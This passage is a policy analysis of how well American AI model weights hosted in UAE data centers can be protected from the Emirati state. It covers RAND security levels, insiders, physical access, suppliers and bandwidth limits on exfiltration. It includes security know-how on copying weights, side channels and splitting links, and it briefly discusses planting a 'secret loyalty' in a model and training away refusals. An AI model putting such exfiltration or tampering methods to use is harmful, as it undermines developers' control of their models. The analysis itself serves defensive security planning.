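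SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. From SL4 up, a developer has to build its most important protections into hardware, because a capable state may know of many unfixed software flaws. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

These levels are expert judgments, and the experts disagreed most about the highest ones. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also scored how likely each kind of attack was to succeed, but it generally assumed a victim with only basic protections. The scores therefore don't measure the odds of stealing weights from a well-defended cloud provider.

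Most of RAND's analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly, but it warned that companies would have a "significantly harder time" protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for hacking or physical operations at home. The UAE has such a history if Citizen Lab's attributions are right, since Ahmed Mansoor lived there when his devices were attacked. A security level that is adequate in Virginia may therefore be too low in Abu Dhabi.

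The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly, and cites sources on leaks at Meta and the French company Mistral. Both can be true because a leak needn't involve a break-in. But RAND's experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a theft could have gone unreported.

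### Stricter designs since 2024

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top security level, SL5, into draft requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The attacker they consider is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, using secret techniques and access that a state has built up over decades.

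The draft would put the machines that use the weights in isolated "weight enclaves," which could run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Two authorized people would always have to be present in the secure area, and the chips would have to detect tampering. According to MATS, a research training program, the task force's team is now building mock SL5 data centers with AI developers.

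None of this would suit the service OpenAI sells in the UAE, because the draft bans all connections to outside networks and a ChatGPT customer in Dubai needs one. The draft bans them because it is mainly for developers using AI to automate their own research.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) comes closer to that use. It proposes special buildings for running finished models, divided into strictly separated parts. Some links between the parts would carry data in only one direction, and engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. RAND now thinks proven technology is enough to build such a site, a marked change from its 2024 view of SL5. But the software would be fixed, and connections and physical access would be tightly limited. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, and it still urges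 detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

A commercial service in the UAE will therefore probably run for some years at a site that falls short of SL5. Even common data center standards may not be suitable for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used ones were not designed to protect AI training. NIST, the US standards agency, is still working out where the gaps are, and its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a draft.

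### Legal orders

A state that hosts an American company's servers has courts, police and regulators with direct power over the company's local staff, whereas a foreign government can't simply order the company to unlock a server in Virginia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that local law may let a government compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies have laws that don't fully match American interests.

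An official can order an engineer in Abu Dhabi to unlock a model's weights and forbid her to tell anyone, but she can't unlock them if the key is stored on a system in the United States. The official then has to pressure the company's executives, who can call their lawyers and the State Department.

The best defense is therefore to ensure that nobody in the country can release the weights. But the government can still threaten the company's permits, electricity or contracts, and RAND's list includes cases in which a company's leaders secretly agree to provide access. An American company that did so would risk its reputation and its standing with Washington, so this seems unlikely, but the pressure to agree would grow with the amount it had invested.

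The Emirati record contains little about government orders to technology companies. The closest case is ToTok, a messaging app that American officials said the Emirati government used for spying, though this remains unproven. According to sworn testimony, DarkMatter executives worked on hacking operations while on assignment to a government agency, which suggests that the state may not need a formal order when it deals with an Emirati company. Who holds the encryption keys would then matter far more at a site run by Core42 than at one run by Microsoft.

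### Insiders

Any government can try to recruit an employee, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk. A recruiter can hide his link to a spy agency by posing as a journalist, a competitor or a campaigner against secrecy, whichever the employee is most likely to help. Saudi Arabia recruited an employee at Twitter, and the UAE persuaded former American intelligence staff to work on Project Raven, so distance and nationality offer little protection.

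A host state also has power over where employees live and whether they can leave. Many of the people who maintain an Emirati data center are likely to be foreigners whose right to stay depends on a residence permit, and their families may live there too. An official could pressure an employee from a poor country by threatening deportation, without having to pay anything like the $300,000 that the Saudi official's source at Twitter received. Staff from abroad also have to carry their phones and laptops through Emirati airports, and RAND notes that states often get access to travelers' devices at airports.

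Spies could try to get into a data center by hacking its technicians' phones. The strongest evidence for this method in the Emirati record is the use of Pegasus spyware against Princess Haya's lawyers, assistant and security staff, which the English court tied to the ruler of Dubai rather than to Abu Dhabi.

The usual defense is to give very few people access to the weights and to require more than one of them to approve anything sensitive. Some of RAND's experts thought a model couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Limiting access is easier because most staff can use a model through software that never lets them copy it.

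Thiergart and colleagues propose interviewing people with the most sensitive jobs, checking their references and continuing to monitor them. They admit that a private company may be unable to vet people well enough without government help. In the UAE, the Emirati government is best placed to check a local employee's background, but its help would not guard against employees working for the Emirati state.

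Two-person rules also weaken if the host state can pressure both people. Two technicians with the same employer, the same visa sponsor and children at schools in the same city aren't very independent. A developer could fix much of this by requiring the second approval to come from someone in the United States.

### Physical access

Spies working abroad have to get past the guards, avoid arrest and leave the country. RAND describes attackers who posed as night janitors to plant recording devices on computers at a London bank, and robbers who broke into a Chicago data center. The Emirati police could enter a data center in Abu Dhabi openly, stay all week, and return after a technical expert had studied what they found.

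According to RAND, a skilled attacker with even brief physical access to the machines can often leave something behind that collects passwords or opens a way in later, so disk encryption alone does not keep out someone who can touch them.

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor. Before the developer sends the decryption key, the processor provides cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it has loaded. This is designed to prevent even a technician with full control of the surrounding computer from reading the weights.

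Anthropic and the security company Irregular published a paper on the technique. It describes an arrangement with three parties who don't have to trust each other: the model's owner, the customer whose data it processes, and the company running the machines. The paper explains that the weights can't stay encrypted throughout because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are not yet mature enough to run a large model at the necessary speed. Irregular, whose chief executive helped write RAND's report, notes that RAND strongly recommends the technique for SL4 and SL5.

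Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers of current chips don't claim their confidential computing can withstand physical attacks. They add that Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the family used in Stargate UAE's GB300 systems, rely on a separate processor for some of this protection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes new hardware to protect weights in places where today's protected processors aren't good enough.

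A host state with time and a good laboratory might defeat confidential computing, though the work would be difficult. Nothing in the UAE's record shows that it has the skill to do this. Its known hackers attack phones and office computers remotely. It might hire specialists, as it did for Project Raven.

Physical security also depends on who responds to an alarm. The American rules for classified facilities, on which the SL5 draft relies, require someone to respond within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores classified material. In Abu Dhabi the company could employ its own guards, but any armed reinforcements would be Emirati. A fence and a guardroom can delay burglars until the police arrive, but they would do little to stop the police if the state sent them to take the weights. The site therefore needs machines that erase their keys when opened, and a way to alert people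 in another country before anyone can cut the connection.

### Equipment and suppliers

A data center needs cooling, locks, cameras, cables and spare parts, and an attacker could get in through any of the suppliers. RAND recounts how thieves stole card details from the American retailer Target after getting into its network through its heating and cooling system. RAND also cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and German intelligence secretly bought. For decades, they could read the encrypted messages of governments that used its machines.

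The UAE's national security adviser openly chairs G42, whose subsidiary Khazna builds many of the country's data centers, while a distant state would have to break into a supplier or buy one in secret. If Khazna provides the building, it may choose the contractors who maintain the power and cooling, and know where every cable runs. The Emirati authorities can also delay or inspect equipment at the border. This doesn't mean Khazna has done anything wrong, but its tenants are trusting a supplier with unusually close ties to the state.

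An AI developer does not need to be as strict with a landlord as Mozilla was with DarkMatter, as long as the building's systems stay completely separate from the computers that hold the weights.

The SL5 draft also proposes that developers keep a list of suppliers and the risks each presents, and inspect important parts with X-rays and electrical tests before using them. Two encryption devices from different manufacturers would protect each link between sites, so that a hidden flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

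American proposals on data center suppliers tend to focus on China. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the Commerce Department map data center supply chains and discourage companies from buying Chinese components. That would help protect an Emirati site from Beijing, but it would do little about a contractor in Abu Dhabi who installs uncompromised American equipment and also takes instructions from Emirati intelligence.

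Investors can gain influence in a similar way. RAND describes how a shareholder might promote a partnership that gives another organization legitimate access to a company's systems, and makes vetting investors part of SL4. MGX's shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make this relevant to the UAE, though there is no sign that MGX has asked for access to weights. The sensible precaution is for a developer's security staff to review projects a large investor proposes the same way they would review a stranger's.

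### Networks

Of the routes to model weights, the UAE has the longest record in remote hacking, where hosting helps it least. The hacking group Stealth Falcon, which may be Emirati, has used a previously unknown Windows flaw and a tool for collecting an organization's passwords. It could use these against a developer's San Francisco offices even if the developer had no machines in Abu Dhabi. An attacker can also train an imitation of a model on its answers to large numbers of questions, without any access to the site.

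Hosting gives the state more influence over the lines that carry data to and from the building. The UAE has restricted calls on WhatsApp and Skype, so it has some control over internet traffic. But if the developer encrypts its connections properly, a government tapping the cable can see roughly how much data passes and when, but can't read it. Cutting the cable would stop the service without giving the government a copy of the weights.

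A host state may also benefit from being near the computers, which give off faint radio signals and sounds and vary in how much power they draw. Researchers have used such traces to recover encryption keys. Most experts think a whole model is too large to leak this way, but a key is far smaller. SL5 sites would guard against this with shielded rooms and filtered power supplies, which a developer has to plan before construction begins.

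Network defenses also have lapses, and a state may need only one to succeed. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks supposedly cut off from the internet communicated with it by accident about 300 times a year. Microsoft, a major cloud provider, accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems among breaches at leading AI companies.

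### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to send a full copy over a network depends on the speed of the connection:

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

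At the top speed, a thief could finish before a security team met to discuss the first alarm, but over the slowest link, at 1 megabit, the team would have three months to notice. A thief using only a tenth of that link to avoid detection would need about two and a half years. OpenAI changed the models it offered in the UAE at least twice within about three months in 2026, so a slow thief could end up with an old model.

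A slow link can still support a useful AI service because text takes up little data. If a model writes 50 text fragments a second and each takes about four bytes, one conversation needs 1,600 bits a second. A 1-megabit link could then carry around 600 conversations at once, or somewhat fewer after encryption and formatting. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar bandwidth limit for checking compliance with AI treaties. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. The group could answer questions but couldn't usefully join a large training run.

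Bandwidth limits give less protection at a large site. Serving 60,000 conversations at once takes about 100 megabits a second, and a thief who gained control of that whole link could copy the model in a day. Splitting the site into 100 groups of chips, each with its own limit of 1 megabit a second, doesn't help if the thief controls all of them and takes a different part of the model from each. Images and video need much more capacity than text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits for much the same reason. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought they would fail to stop theft while damaging the service.

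A limit on how much data can leave the site is still worth having, provided that hardware enforces it and the developer also monitors how much of the allowance each group uses. Unlike most defenses, it still works after an attacker has broken into the computers behind it. Thiergart and colleagues rely on it for that reason, although they note that it works only if the model is much larger than the answers leaving the site.

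A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying hardware out of the building. Carrying a one-terabyte drive to a car in ten minutes moves data faster than a 10-gigabit-per-second link. Encryption can make a stolen drive useless, but a running machine is a greater risk because whoever controls the building can examine it in place. The SL5 draft would have staff carry large files between sites on encrypted drives, so guards would need to know which drives staff were allowed to remove.

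The UAE has little reason to steal chips for their own sake. Brookings notes that some AI processors are small enough to smuggle, but the Emirati government can now buy advanced ones without an American license.

### Seizing a site, altering a model and reading prompts

RAND's scale covers only theft or imitation of the weights. A host state could do other harmful things, and the defenses against them differ.

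During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent soldiers into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. A government that did this in Abu Dhabi would control the processors and could shut the service down, but it would not automatically get the model. If the machines erased their keys as the soldiers came in, the model files would stay encrypted. The seizure would also be public. Seizure is therefore a poor way to steal weights, but the possibility gives the host state bargaining power, especially if customers elsewhere come to depend on the site.

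Altering a model is harder to notice than stealing it. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes keeping a model secret from preventing unauthorized changes to it, such as a "secret loyalty" that makes it favor someone's interests without telling its users. An attacker could want an Emirati ministry's model to report certain questions, or a foreign company's model to write slightly insecure code. A limit on outgoing data would not stop this, because the attacker sends data in, and the change may be small. The developer can detect changes by comparing the weights on the machines with a trusted original, using a short digital fingerprint that changes if even one number in the weights does. This check is easy to run and strong, as long as the attacker can't also tamper with the system that performs it.

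Reading prompts requires the least data. A conversation of 5,000 characters is about 5 kilobytes, so a spy using the 1-megabit link from the earlier example could send out about two million a day. Many conversations would not need to leave the country, because OpenAI stores those of eligible customers in the UAE. A spy might also need only one person's account, such as a lawyer's.

The UAE's record of spying on people's messages points most directly to the danger that it could read customers' conversations with a model. Confidential computing can protect prompts while the model processes them, but stored conversations need separate encryption, with keys that neither the data center's staff nor its landlord can use. Even strong protection for the weights may leave these conversations exposed.

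Training at the site would also put the developer's methods at risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 kinds of attack on such knowledge, and a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Neither encryption nor a slow network link can stop an engineer from talking. A developer that wants to protect its methods should therefore keep research and training out of the country, even if it is comfortable running finished models there.

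### Where the UAE belongs on the scale

RAND's fourth class of attackers includes many intelligence agencies and the leading state-sponsored hacking groups. RAND does not assign the UAE to a class, but remote Emirati operations seem to fit best at the lower end of the fourth.

Stealth Falcon is the main reason to place the UAE that high in RAND's classes. The group writes its own tools and has kept spying on governments for many years, which few criminal groups do. The UAE has also had access to some of the best phone spyware on the market. RAND's classes measure what an operation can use, so a bought exploit counts as much as one developed in-house.

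The top class looks too high for the UAE. The country could afford the $1 billion budget in the SL5 draft, which is small compared with its state investment funds, but money can't quickly buy techniques years ahead of public knowledge or access that a state has built up over decades. The UAE-linked operator also kept using Pegasus domains after they were exposed, which counts against placing the UAE in the top class.

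This rating could be one class too high or too low. The evidence that Stealth Falcon works for the UAE is circumstantial. If it doesn't, the UAE's publicly known operations have relied largely on bought tools and hired foreigners, which might fit the third class better. But researchers mostly catch operations that go badly, so a hidden Emirati team that had broken into a major cloud provider would probably not appear in the public record.

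A single scale also describes a host state poorly. RAND assumes that an attacker strong enough for one class can do everything in the classes below, so skill, money and physical reach rise together. The UAE may have only moderate skill at attacking a secure processor, but at home it can send armed men into the building, question the staff and keep them from leaving. Few attackers can do that abroad. The UAE has these powers whether or not Stealth Falcon is Emirati, so a developer has the same reason to guard against the UAE's police and officials even if the country's hackers belong in the third class.

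A developer running valuable models in the UAE should therefore aim for at least SL4 against hacking and adopt some SL5 measures for the building, its staff and the keys. Companies have publicly promised much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3. Their actual defenses may be stronger than promised, particularly at a site they know to be sensitive, but no company has published enough about its machines there for outsiders to tell.

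## Would the UAE try to take the weights?

The UAE probably has more to lose than to gain by stealing an American model today. It depends on the United States for chips and help against Iran, and its government agencies can already pay to use the models. Its hacking record is good evidence that it will spy on people in friendly countries, but weak evidence that it wants to steal technology. The balance would change if relations with Washington broke down, or if Emirati leaders came to believe that nobody would catch or punish them.

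### The case that it would

If the attributions are right, the UAE has been hacking people for more than a decade, and exposure has not stopped it. Pegasus attacks linked to the UAE continued for years after Citizen Lab exposed the attack on Ahmed Mansoor, and Stealth Falcon, which may be Emirati, was still active in 2025 and using new tools.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed also leads both the country's security and its AI efforts, so an Emirati intelligence agency that wanted G42's help would not have to approach an outsider, who might refuse or tell others.

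Tahnoon may also value advanced AI more than most officials do. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a foreign official who described several Emirati leaders as "true believers" in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly every kind of task. According to the official, Tahnoon thinks AI will soon be able to do any human job and will transform national security. This is one unnamed official's account of what Tahnoon believes, and CSIS notes that Tahnoon has made no public statement on the subject.

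CSIS also says that G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. If so, some people who worked on hacking may have moved to G42, which now owns data centers. But CSIS doesn't identify the staff or assets that moved. It also says that DarkMatter no longer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the answer DarkMatter filed in an American court in October 2025.

*Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, links G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, to "Dark Matters and Pegasus," which it calls Emirati companies. The Pegasus spyware comes from Israel, so "Pegasus" here is either another firm with the same name or a mix-up with the spyware.

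The UAE also openly wants its own AI. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes Falcon and Jais, two families of open models built in Abu Dhabi, as an attempt to combine self-reliance with foreign partnerships. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports Xiao's October 2026 comment that the country could export intelligence rather than energy. But if it rented its best models from California, the supplier could cut off those exports. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes depending on a service that foreigners operate from having a model that a country can run itself.

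The UAE's ambition to have its own AI explains why a stolen model would be useful, but that ambition alone is not evidence of a plan to steal one. Many governments want their own AI and can buy or build it.

### Who the known targets were

The UAE has probably hacked people in allied countries, which people who expect an attempt can cite as evidence. The firmest example is the English family court's finding about Princess Haya and her lawyers, though it concerns the ruler of Dubai rather than Abu Dhabi. Citizen Lab also linked the UAE to the hacking of Rania Dridi, a television presenter in London. Loujain Alhathloul says DarkMatter took messages from her phone while she was in the United States, but no court has decided whether it did. Stealth Falcon attacked a defense company in Turkey, a NATO member.

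The people hacked in Britain and the United States interested Gulf rulers for political or personal reasons. Hacking them risked a diplomatic quarrel, and the UAE seems to have accepted that risk. Taking OpenAI's model weights, its most valuable property, would do much more direct harm to American interests, so the UAE's past hacking is only a rough guide to whether it would try.

Skeptics reply that the UAE hacks critics and rivals and has shown little interest in commercial secrets. Most known cases fit that description. Mansoor, Dridi, Alhathloul and the Al Jazeera staff were activists or worked in journalism, and Princess Haya was fighting a ruler in court. CSIS, citing a 2025 Wired article, describes the targets as journalists, human rights activists and members of the opposition. Stealth Falcon first targeted dissidents and later targeted governments.

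The Turkish company is the main exception. The attackers may have wanted to copy any weapon designs it held or to learn about Turkey's military plans, and their tools would have suited either purpose. None of the victims in these cases is an American technology company.

The list of victims makes the skeptics' claim look stronger than it is, because a company that loses a trade secret is unlikely to go to Citizen Lab. Security companies such as ESET and Check Point do see attacks on businesses, but the Stealth Falcon operations they have described mostly targeted governments. That gives the claim some independent support, though not enough to conclude that the UAE doesn't steal technology.

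### What the UAE could lose

The United States could restrict the UAE's supply of AI chips quickly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for advanced chips sold to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it saw an unusually high risk that buyers there would send them elsewhere. The department used a procedure that let it skip advance notice and public comment, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The UAE was not on the list, but the department could presumably add it the same way.

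G42 has already given up a good deal to keep its access to American chips. A representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion in Chinese hardware, although another admitted that much of it had already lost value. G42 has also held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, according to a Bloomberg report cited in EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Emirati leaders would be unlikely to consider giving up control of their main AI company if they thought they could easily do without American chips.

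The war has also made American protection more valuable to the UAE. Iran has fired thousands of drones and missiles at the country (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). One Emirati strategist told CSIS that on AI, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S."

Dependence on the United States can also give the UAE a reason to steal the weights. G42 and Core42 still have to become American companies or win a renewal by April 2027. Export-control experts told EnterpriseAM they had never seen such a condition before. An Emirati planner might conclude that Washington can change its terms at any time, and that the UAE should have a model nobody can take away.

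But a stolen model wouldn't replace the missile defenses or future chips that the UAE needs from the United States. As long as it needs them, its dependence probably gives it more reason to leave the weights alone than to steal them.

### When an attempt would pay

Suppose Emirati leaders weighed an attempt purely by its costs and benefits. It would pay when

chance of success × gain > chance of detection × loss

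The UAE would keep any weights it stole even if it were caught, because nobody can recall a copy. A detected attempt would bring a loss even if the theft failed. "Detection" here means that the United States learns of the attempt, blames the UAE and punishes it, because a security alarm alone causes the UAE no loss.

If the attempt has an even chance of success, the model is worth 10, and everything the UAE could lose is worth 100, the expected gain is 0.5 × 10, or 5. The expected loss is 100 times the chance of detection, so the attempt is worthwhile only if that chance is below 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but changing them shows which assumptions matter most.

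| Situation | Chance of success | Gain | Loss | Pays if detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 5% |
| Break with Washington | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| Much more capable model | 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 20% |
| Break and more capable model | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 100% |
| Better-protected weights | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| Customer access meets most needs | 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 1% |

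**A break with Washington** would leave the UAE with less to lose by taking the weights, because the United States couldn't threaten to withdraw chips or protection it had already withdrawn. The UAE might also have more to gain, since Emirati customers would lose their accounts. But OpenAI and Microsoft could erase the models from their Emirati machines as soon as relations worsened. A government that expected a break would therefore have the most reason to take the weights beforehand, while they were still in the country.

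The UAE might also prepare for a theft without stealing anything yet, for example by hiding a device in a data center in case it wanted to use it later. If someone found the device, officials could blame a contractor, so discovery would harm the UAE less than a failed theft would. Even after years of good relations, a developer could be wrong to assume that nobody had tampered with its machines.

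A more capable model is worth more to a thief. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that getting a model's weights is equivalent to having trained it, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Saving that money would matter little to the UAE, which has vast state funds, but a stolen model would also give it the product of expertise it can't quickly hire. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States.

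Still, a stolen copy could soon be out of date, because having a model doesn't mean knowing how to build the next one. The gain would be much larger and last longer if the model were good enough at AI research to help whoever stole it build a successor.

**Poor monitoring** doesn't change the 5% threshold, but it lowers the chance of detection. With the starting values and a 30% chance of detection, an attempt has an expected loss of 30 and an expected gain of 5, and no sensible government would try it. At 3%, the expected loss is only 3, which is less than the expected gain. A developer can therefore deter a theft by improving its monitoring, even if it can't make the theft harder.

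A 5% threshold is less reassuring than it may sound, because several things have to happen before the UAE suffers a loss. If the developer has a 40% chance of noticing an attempt, investigators then have a 50% chance of tying it to the Emirati state, and there is then a 25% chance that Washington imposes a serious penalty, the combined chance is 5%.

Investigators would have few suspects if someone had opened a machine inside a guarded building in Abu Dhabi, and many more if someone had broken in over the internet. The UAE might also be able to blame Chinese spies, because American officials worry so much about China.

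Washington might choose not to punish the UAE even if the evidence were good. Former Commerce Department officials told CBS News (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*) that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that their superiors did nothing. The officials spoke anonymously, and the case involved chips, not weights. The president's family also has a financial tie to Tahnoon, who bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Donald Trump and his Middle East envoy, according to Just Security.

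Past exposure seems to have done the UAE little harm in Washington. By 2021 the attack on Mansoor, the ToTok allegations, the Al Jazeera hacking and the English court's finding were all public. The Biden administration still made the UAE a "major defense partner" in 2024, and the Trump administration gave it privileged access to American technology in 2026. Emirati leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington forgives hacking. Assuming it would also forgive a theft from OpenAI would be a large risk, because the company would have its own lawyers, allies in Congress and the power to withdraw its service.

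The formula also assumes that one careful person decides for the whole country. If the English court was right, agents of Dubai's ruler risked an international scandal over a family dispute and lost the country its Pegasus contract. A calculation of the national interest would not have predicted their actions. An ambitious official might attempt a theft that the president would have forbidden, or might badly underestimate the chance of getting caught.

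### What customers can get without stealing

Emirati ministries and state companies can already use American models for most ordinary work, such as checking permits or summarizing documents. As paying customers, they also get regular upgrades and help from OpenAI's engineers, which someone who stole the weights would not get.

Stargate UAE was the first project in OpenAI's program to help governments build "sovereign AI capability" in coordination with Washington. The program gives the UAE a lawful way to ask for more control. The website Red Hot Cyber found no indication that the government would get access to the model's internals or the right to change how it works, but Emirati officials can keep negotiating for such terms at little risk.

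A customer account has limits that matter to a security service. The developer can refuse certain requests, may be able to see what the customer asks, and can close the account. Microsoft's deal with G42 reportedly forbids G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, according to CSIS. An agency that wanted a model to sort through thousands of intercepted messages might therefore want a copy it could run without Microsoft's permission.

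The UAE's hacking record suggests a motive for taking the weights. The state has collected other people's private messages for years, and a model that never refuses requests and that nobody else can monitor would help it read them. But it doesn't have to steal one. It can download an open model, train away any refusals, and run it on its own chips with no foreign company watching. *Sovereign by necessity?* similarly recommends that countries worried about losing access to closed models keep lawfully obtained copies of open weights and the computers to run them.

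The gain from theft is therefore only how much better the stolen model is than the best one the UAE can get legally for the same secret purpose. If open models are nearly as good as closed ones, the gain is small. It would be large if OpenAI or Anthropic built a model far better than any open one at something a state badly wanted, such as finding software flaws, and refused to sell that ability to the UAE.

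### What has worried American officials

In June 2025, a month after the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus, American officials still hadn't agreed on the security conditions for exporting the chips. Sources told Reuters that the officials doubted the UAE could keep American technology from reaching Washington's adversaries and were concerned about its relationship with China. *US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, The New Arab's version of the Reuters report, says the conditions would probably exclude Chinese equipment and restrict the employment of Chinese nationals, but it doesn't mention the UAE's own hacking.

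The following month, officials discussed cutting off G42's direct access to AI chips, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that a reader copied into the comments under IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025).

Commerce Department staff also advised against loosening controls on the UAE in 2025, as Politico later reported. They warned that G42 used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and relied on unprotected systems that outsiders might have been able to enter. Senior officials disregarded the advice, according to Mail.ru's Russian-language summary of the Politico report. The summary is second-hand and mistakenly says that Xiao runs Core42. The warning about unprotected systems would apply to model weights too, but the staff mainly feared that China would get in.

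David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, called such fears "bogus" in March 2026. Combs reported his argument that Iran wouldn't be bombing Emirati data centers if they were serving China. This is a poor argument because Iran attacks the UAE as a partner of the United States, which doesn't show where every chip or file in the country ends up. It also doesn't address the concern that the Emirati government might take a model for itself.

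### What analysts argue from

Analysts who support Gulf hosting mostly want to keep the region from aligning with China and to use its energy and money. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argues that the deals will make the Gulf states more reliant on American technology if Washington enforces tight security. Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026) proposes fitting exported chips with location trackers and judging the partnership by how often and when chips go missing. These trackers can show that a chip has left Abu Dhabi, but they can't detect whether someone has copied the weights loaded on it.

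Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute thinks the uncertainty of American policy is the larger problem, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). At the same event, Georgia Adamson, who co-wrote the CSIS report, pointed to cyber threats and Iran's attacks on data centers.

Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, also sees promise in the partnerships but focuses more on who controls what. Microsoft and G42 have a binding security agreement that provides for a joint compliance committee, financial penalties and arbitration in London. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault" to isolate its chips and model weights from the rest of the building. When Chavez was writing, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement.

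The Microsoft agreement would be useful if G42 misbehaved. But it is between two companies, so it would not bind an intelligence agency that told a G42 employee to copy the weights. The financial penalties would fall on G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

CSIS would support Microsoft's projects in the UAE but remains wary of the country's larger ambitions. It warns that keeping weights abroad makes theft more likely, particularly if the data center's security is inadequate. It also describes the Emirati hacking of journalists and activists, but in a passage about whether G42 has really cut its ties to China. Its reasons for distrust include investments that G42 moved to another fund under Tahnoon and a 2024 joint exercise between the Emirati and Chinese air forces.

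The strongest critics of the July 2026 export rule don't rely on the hacking record either. Just Security argues that the rule makes it easier for China to use American chips remotely, puts important computers within range of Iranian missiles, and gives away American leverage for very little. It also warns that weights may become harder to protect from theft because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, a concern that applies to any thief, not just the UAE. Even The Cipher Brief, which brings up Xiao's past, then argues from the threats posed by China, Iran and Russia.

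RAND comes closest to arguing from past conduct when it warns about countries that have used state power for hacking at home, but it describes a type of country and does not assess the UAE's intentions.

The focus on China leaves Emirati intentions largely unexamined. That focus is understandable, because China is a more capable rival and has more to gain from American technology.

### How Emirati companies and officials reply

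In July 2026, Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the criticism of the export rule "inaccurate" and said the UAE's higher status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

He could be right about smuggling. A country with privileged access to American chips has more reason to catch people who divert them, since it could lose that access. The change seems less likely to protect American models from the Emirati state, because Washington had used export licenses to impose security conditions on earlier shipments, and the approved buyers no longer need those licenses.

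G42 had defended itself in similar terms before the rule. Xiao said in October 2024 that the UAE had shown how it could "guarantee the safety and security of this technology." Another G42 executive told CSIS that the company was collateral damage in America's contest with China, and favored letting the United States keep its newest chips to itself for a time. These replies address critics' usual accusation that G42 might help China.

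In October 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, described the partnership with the US as "stronger and more determined than ever" (Combs, 2026, *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says*). An ambassador would say so in any case, but the UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the US. A government planning to steal from its partner would be unlikely to commit so much money there, although the pledge is for future investment, which the UAE could scale back.

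G42 told EnterpriseAM that it would continue to comply fully with "all applicable requirements." Stealing a model would plainly break American law. But the US government doesn't seem to enforce any export control on weights, so G42 could keep its promise without accepting any specific duty to protect the weights in its buildings. A more useful commitment would be to let American inspectors examine the machines without notice.
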